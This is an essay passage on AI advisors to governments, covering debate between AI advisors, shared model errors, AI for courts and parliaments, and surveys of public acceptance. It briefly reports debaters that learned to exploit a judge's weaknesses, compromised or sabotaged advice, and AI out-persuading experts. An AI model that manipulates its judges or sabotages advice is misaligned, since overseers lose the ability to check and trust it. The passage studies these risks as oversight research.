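Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Their results with a single advisor show how poorly people can tell good advice from bad. Judges who were initially wrong reached the right answer 75% of the time when the advisor correctly contradicted them, but judges who were initially right gave up the right answer 51% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

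The larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human judges. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, so the low starting accuracy was partly deliberate. Debate improved accuracy, but judges finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Voting did better. Combining the answers of several people who had read a debate, with more weight given to confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

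Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A government that tried to save ministers' time by having a small model judge the debates would be taking a considerable risk.

These comparisons also set a low bar for debate, since nobody should follow an advisor that is wrong half the time. A superhuman advisor is nearly always right, so debate has to lead to better decisions than simply following its advice. *Confirmation bias* tested something closer to this situation. It gave 192 people access to a model that was right 75% of the time and told them it was mostly but not always right. Showing them arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

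Debate might still be worth having when somebody could have tampered with the advice. Suppose it made the minister right 88% of the time, as in the study of the hidden stories. She would still do better to follow an honest advisor that is right 95% of the time. But if compromised advice costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, judging a debate beats following the advisor once about 0.8% of its recommendations are compromised, against about 3.4% for deciding alone in the earlier model. (This assumes that she notices sabotage as reliably as other wrong answers and that nobody has compromised the rival as well.)

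A simpler arrangement may give most of the benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model proposed an answer it believed, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. On programming and logic problems, this beat a single advisor in three of five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. One independent critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the tasks had answers that a computer could check.

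### Three advisors, or one advisor three times

A minister could also skip the argument and count votes. Suppose she has three advisors, each right on 95% of yes/no questions. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 99.3%.

If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 95% of the time, the same as a single advisor. The table also includes a case in between, where all three share half of each advisor's mistakes.

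| Mistakes the advisors share | Wrong majorities in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| None, except by chance | 7 |
| Half | 27 |
| All | 50 |

Adding advisors doesn't correct the mistakes they all share. If a hundred advisors give the same wrong answers to 25 questions, a majority vote will still get those questions wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap by dividing the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For two of the minister's advisors, the result would be about 3% if their mistakes were independent, 34% if they shared half of them and 100% if they shared all of them.

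Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer, and that this was more common among more accurate models. One pair from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

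Some of this overlap may come from flawed tests. If the official answer is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions this as a possible cause, along with shared biases in training. It found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confidently wrong together, but on only 12 questions, too few to be statistically significant. Still, if better models really are more alike, the problem will be worst with superhuman advisors.

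At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law. When only one model is right, the others outvote it, but a debate might still reach the right answer if that model could show the judge why the others were wrong.

### Choosing the advisors and judging between them

A leader who picks both advisors can pick two that agree with him, and Moens's finding would then apply to machines as well. Competition works only if the advisors want different things. In the flood-defence example, the minister wanted to spend 50 million dirhams and a single advisor that liked spending got 90 million. A rival that wants to spend as little as possible could beat the 90 million proposal by proposing 11 million, which is slightly closer to what she wants. Each advisor then has to keep moving closer to 50 million to avoid losing. If the rival also likes spending, and neither minds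 whose proposal she accepts, both will propose 90 million. The UAE's 32 assistants would protect its ministers only if some of them wanted different things.

Variety also seems to help panels of AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also started with more accurate answers, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

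The best person to choose the rival is therefore someone who would prefer a different answer, such as the finance ministry for a spending plan or the opposition for a constitutional reform. George's condition about resources matters here too, because an opposition that can afford only a much weaker model would supply a critic that loses even when it is right.

The minister must then judge between two advisors who both know more than she does. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, in which a novice who could never choose a good move can still read the final score. Debate works when the dispute narrows to something she can check, like the single invoice. It is much harder with a forecast that rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one of them does little to settle the question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, debate can turn soft information into hard information, but only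 if there is verifiable evidence to find.

If no such check is available, the more persuasive advisor may win. Honest debaters can fail to rebut a long, complicated false argument in a short space, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Training debaters to win seems to help judges on the whole, but Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. This is more worrying because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade expert humans. A second, equally persuasive advisor restores some balance, though the minister may then be choosing between two arguments that would each have convinced her on its own.

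Debate also takes up her time. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes, so debating 30 decisions a day would take her about five and a half hours. She would have to save debate for the decisions where sabotage could do the most harm.

Debate cannot settle a question about goals by showing which answer is true. If one advisor argues for closing a rural hospital and the other for keeping it open, a minister will hear that closing it would shorten waits and lengthen ambulance journeys. She may then notice that she is trading one group's interests against another's, which a single recommendation could have hidden. I think this is the strongest reason to give her two advisors even when one is nearly always right.

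### Separate advisors for separate branches

A minister can stop listening to a rival advisor, but she cannot dismiss one that serves parliament or the courts. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, suggested in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems. She doubts that checks and balances designed for human speeds will keep working if only some institutions have very fast and capable AI.

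Suppose a ministry follows an advisor that is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, and a judge reviews all 1,000 with her own, equally accurate advisor. If the two advisors' mistakes are independent, hers will disagree with about 47 of the ministry's 50 mistakes and, wrongly, with about 47 of its correct decisions. She can then concentrate on fewer than 100 cases. If the advisors share half of their mistakes, hers will catch only about 24 of the 50. If she uses the same model as the ministry, it will probably approve nearly all of the ministry's mistakes.

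So it matters who chooses the judge's system. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, are open to independent judges choosing their own AI models. They worry more about the whole judiciary coming to use one product built by a large technology company. They also note that a judge may have no duty to disclose that she consulted an AI. Without disclosure, a losing party cannot know whether the ministry's advisor also advised the court.

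If judges choose their own models, two defendants with identical cases might get different sentences because their judges preferred different models. Appeal courts already correct some of the differences between judges, but they could not easily trace this one unless judges recorded which model they had used. Free choice also doesn't guarantee variety, since 500 judges may all choose the most popular product.

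Schneier and Sanders would like legislators to have trustworthy AI tools under their exclusive control, so that they depend less on lobbyists to turn their principles into law. They mention that the French government produced an AI model to help Parliament consider amendments. Such a model may save a lot of work, but a parliament that relies on it is taking advice from the executive it is supposed to check. Parliament would need to be able to run and alter the system without the government's permission. It would also need the ministries' data, because an advisor given only what ministers choose to release can argue only about the options they have disclosed.

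## Surveys of whether the public accepts decisions made with AI advice

A parliament or court can use its own AI to challenge a minister's AI advisor, but a government also needs the public to accept its decisions. Researchers have studied this by describing the same decision to several groups, varying AI's role in it, and asking each group how legitimate the decision seems. The answers measure perceived legitimacy, not whether the government has a moral right to rule.

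### Advising and deciding

In April 2019 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an early experiment of this kind with 572 people in Germany. Everyone read a short text about how the EU distributes its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. One group read that politicians made the decision, as they do now. A second group read that an AI system made it alone. A third read that the system suggested the budget and politicians then passed it.

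Starke and Lünich used a common division of political legitimacy into three parts, and participants rated statements about each from 1 to 5:

- *Input legitimacy* is citizens' say. Participants rated whether people like them could voice their opinions and influence the decision.
- *Throughput legitimacy* is the quality of the procedure, which participants rated as more or less fair, satisfactory and appropriate.
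- *Output legitimacy* is the quality of the results. Participants rated whether the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted and agreed with the decision.

The table shows how far the ratings for each use of AI differed from those for politicians alone.

| | AI advises, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
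| Quality of the procedure | −0.07* | −0.35 |
| Achieving the goals | −0.08* | −0.22 |
| Approval of the decision | about 0* | −0.35 |

(An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from zero.)

People felt that citizens had less say when politicians had AI advice, but rated the procedure and the results about as highly as when politicians decided alone. They rated an AI that decided alone lower on every measure, even though it produced an identical budget.

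Ratings of citizens' say had little room to fall, since decisions by politicians alone scored only 1.90 out of 5. The participants were volunteers with more education than the average German. A difference too small to detect may also exist. For the quality of the procedure, the published figures are compatible with a true effect of AI advice between −0.27 and +0.12, calculated from the reported significance level.

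Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, give a more precise estimate. In summer 2022 they surveyed 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, sex and education, about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI proposed the sites, using data that included local opinion, and a regional authority approved them. In the other, a citizens' council proposed the sites to the same authority. Respondents again rated citizens' say lower in the AI version, by 0.23 points. Ratings of the procedure's quality differed by only 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.1, and ratings of the results did not differ detectably.

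The experiment compared the AI with citizens' councils, which German planners do not routinely use. Lünich and colleagues think the gap in citizens' say might be smaller if the AI were compared with an ordinary planning procedure. The experiment did not include an AI that decided alone, so it cannot confirm that people accept AI advice more readily than AI decisions.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of three British studies, reports that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. Participants preferred AI to advise these groups instead of deciding by itself. They thought that AI, much like human experts, would improve the results of decisions more than the procedure or citizens' say in them.

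*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI helping members of parliament was 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Average support for AI or robots deciding in their place was 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan. Support was thus lower for deciding than for helping by 0.72 points in Britain and 0.27 in Japan.

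But respondents in both countries generally disliked even the use of AI for advice. Almost half of the British respondents chose "do not support at all", although the question assumed that AI would help parliamentarians "to take better decisions".

This result looks inconsistent with the German experiments, where AI advice did little harm. The difference is most likely because the experiments compared AI-advised politicians with other human decision-makers, whom people also rated poorly on some measures, whereas the survey gave people nothing to compare AI with. In a German survey, only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions, and Lünich and colleagues similarly suggest that people who reject AI in politics as a general idea may judge a concrete plan more pragmatically. The evidence therefore shows that people tolerate AI advice when a human decides, but not that they want it.

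### If people knew that the minister nearly always agrees

These experiments described a single decision in which the human approved the AI's proposal. None told participants how often politicians followed the AI's suggestions. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether acceptance would fall if people learned that politicians did so 98 times in 100.

Starke and Lünich asked participants how automated the budget process was. The AI-advised version scored 4.16 out of 5, close to the 4.52 for AI alone and far from the 2.11 for politicians alone. Participants also thought politicians played a smaller part when AI advised them (3.41, against 4.45 without it). Yet they rated the procedure about as fair as when politicians decided alone. A human's approval seems to reassure people even when they think a machine did most of the work, perhaps because they assume the human would reject a bad proposal.

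Other evidence suggests that this reassurance is fragile. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain descriptions of AI use in tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the description stressed AI's efficiency, trust in government rose but people felt they had less control. When it stressed that the system was hard to understand, that the government could not easily stop relying on it, or that citizens could not challenge its decisions, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply in all three fields. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", because early benefits encourage governments to use more AI before the drawbacks become visible.

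The version about reliance comes closest to the case of a minister who always agrees with the AI, but such a minister may still have staff who could do the work without the system. The descriptions also concerned the delivery of public services, not advice to a minister.

*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* reports interviews with 20 people who saw a prototype of a welfare service that used AI. Most were positive, partly because humans remained involved. That reason might have disappeared if they had learned that those humans rarely intervened.

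A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether public acceptance depends on how often an official follows AI advice and how carefully her staff check it. Four groups would read that a minister must choose where to build flood defences, and that an AI recommends a site but she decides. Two of these groups would learn that she followed 60 of the AI's last 100 recommendations, and the other two that she followed 98. In each pair, one group would read that her staff spend a week testing every recommendation, and the other that she signs within minutes. A fifth group would read about a minister who decides without AI, and a sixth about an AI that decides alone.

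The description of her checking matters because a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that she has stopped checking. If ratings fell towards those for AI alone whenever she followed 98 recommendations, however carefully she had checked them, people would care about whose view prevails. If ratings fell only when she signed within minutes, people would care about whether she checks. If they did not fall at all, her signature would be enough for them.

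About 400 people in each of the six groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points, assuming that individual ratings typically vary by about one point. That makes 2,400 people in all, not many more than Pickering and colleagues surveyed in Japan. A second round could also tell people that the advisor has been right 95% of the time. Some who objected to agreeing with the advisor 98 times out of 100 might then think it sensible.

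### The subject, the politicians and the result

The subject of the decision seems to matter, though the evidence is patchy. Participants in the three British studies of 2024 thought AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. People would therefore resist an AI advisor on flood-barrier pumps less than one on abortion law. Yet Wuttke and colleagues found much the same pattern in tax, welfare and bail, which differ considerably in political sensitivity.

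Urgency did not make people more accepting of AI advice either. Half of the participants in the wind experiment read a quotation from Germany's economics minister describing energy as a weapon. The quotation made them see the decision as more of a security matter but did not change their view of AI advice. However, the survey took place five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so participants who had not read the quotation may already have been worried about energy.

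People who trust politicians are more accepting of AI advice. In Britain, each extra point of trust in government, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with 0.10 more support for AI helping members of parliament, so someone with the highest trust would score about 0.6 higher than someone with the lowest. Controlling for people's attitudes to AI halves this link. Trust in government had no significant link with support for AI that makes the decisions itself, so it may make people more willing to let politicians consult AI without making them more willing to let AI replace politicians.

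Attitudes to AI itself are more strongly associated with support. Each extra point of agreement that AI is beneficial went with 0.23 more support for AI helping members of parliament. These correlations cannot show that increasing people's trust in politicians or AI would lead them to accept the advice.

Suspicion of an AI advisor can reduce support for politicians' use of it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which messages led people to see chatbots as politically biased. The stronger version of the message reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who received it was less supportive than about 59% of those who did not. General trust in chatbots fell by less than half as much. People may be willing to keep using a chatbot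 they think is biased while objecting to a minister who relies on it.

Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment by Horvath and others in which support for AI in public services fell when private companies were involved, and rose when the system was accurate and citizens could appeal.

People also judge a procedure partly by whether they like its outcome. In the wind experiment, people rated the procedure 0.48 points higher for each extra point of enthusiasm for wind power, whichever version they read. Replacing the citizens' council with an AI made almost no difference. The size of the link between enthusiasm and ratings suggests that a government using AI to reach popular decisions would hear few complaints about the method, mostly from people who had lost something by the decision.

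People do not always reject decisions they disagree with, however. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue and an interactive display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more. This AI helped citizens understand each other and did not advise a ruler, so the result is better evidence about the effect of hearing from other people than about whether people accept a machine's advice.

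### Acceptance without a right to rule

Fulay's display can help people understand why they lost. But it raised perceived legitimacy without changing any decision, and a similar display might also make an unjust decision seem more legitimate. Legitimacy ratings depend on what people see, and a government usually controls much of that. Starke and Lünich's participants knew only what they had read about the AI in a short text, which did not include the criteria it would use to divide the money.

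Survey answers may also be hasty. Revel and Pénigaud point out that ordinary polls collect people's existing opinions on questions and options that someone else chose. In a *deliberative poll*, a representative sample learns about the issue and discusses it before answering again. This would suit a subject such as AI advice, which few respondents can have thought about for long. But a deliberative poll shows only what people would think if they were better informed, and the organisers still choose the options.

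Average ratings also don't show how many people object. A mean of 3 out of 5 could result from everyone choosing 3, or from half choosing 1 and half choosing 5. Satisfying the average respondent is not enough to meet Estlund's requirement that political power be justifiable to every reasonable point of view.

People's dislike of an AI that decides alone also doesn't prove that its rule would be illegitimate, since they might just be prejudiced against machines. Showing that it would be illegitimate requires a separate argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* argues from a theory of legitimacy, rather than from opinion polls, that handing certain kinds of decision to AI would damage political legitimacy.

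Acceptance still matters, because governments depend on people's cooperation. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that Americans' willingness to obey the law depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities treated people fairly, not only on fear of punishment. Opponents can also delay projects they cannot prevent. Lünich and colleagues note that lawsuits can stall German wind projects, and that half the population accepts onshore wind farms in general but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of home. An AI's plan might use the best possible sites and still get fewer turbines built than a worse plan that residents accepted.

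### The cost of telling people

Leaders who saw the outcry over Lee Jae-myung's post may want to keep quiet about AI advice, and experiments suggest that this caution is rational. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain saw political outreach as less legitimate, and trusted the organisation behind it less, when they knew that AI would carry it out. The effect may be strongest for organisations whose outreach people would otherwise welcome, so a well-liked leader could lose the most by being open about AI advice. However, participants judged descriptions of outreach and did not experience it, and a campaign message differs from advice to a minister.

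Findings from journalism are more mixed. Prajod, Cools and Röggla (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, studied how readers respond to notices that a news article used AI. Only some of the notices reduced trust. Readers seem to want information that may make them trust the article less. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed notices, and most of those who preferred a single line still wanted to be able to look up the details.

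A leader who says nothing avoids the penalty unless somebody finds out. Suppose, for illustration, that she loses 1 unit of support if she admits to AI advice and 4 if she is caught hiding it. She then does better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. A general duty to disclose changes this calculation because it makes exposure more likely and more damaging, and because her rivals must also admit to using AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* notes that American and European policymakers are already writing rules that would tell citizens when they encounter AI in politics. These rules concern the messages citizens receive, so a minister who consults an AI in private and announces the decision in her own words could comply without disclosing the advice.
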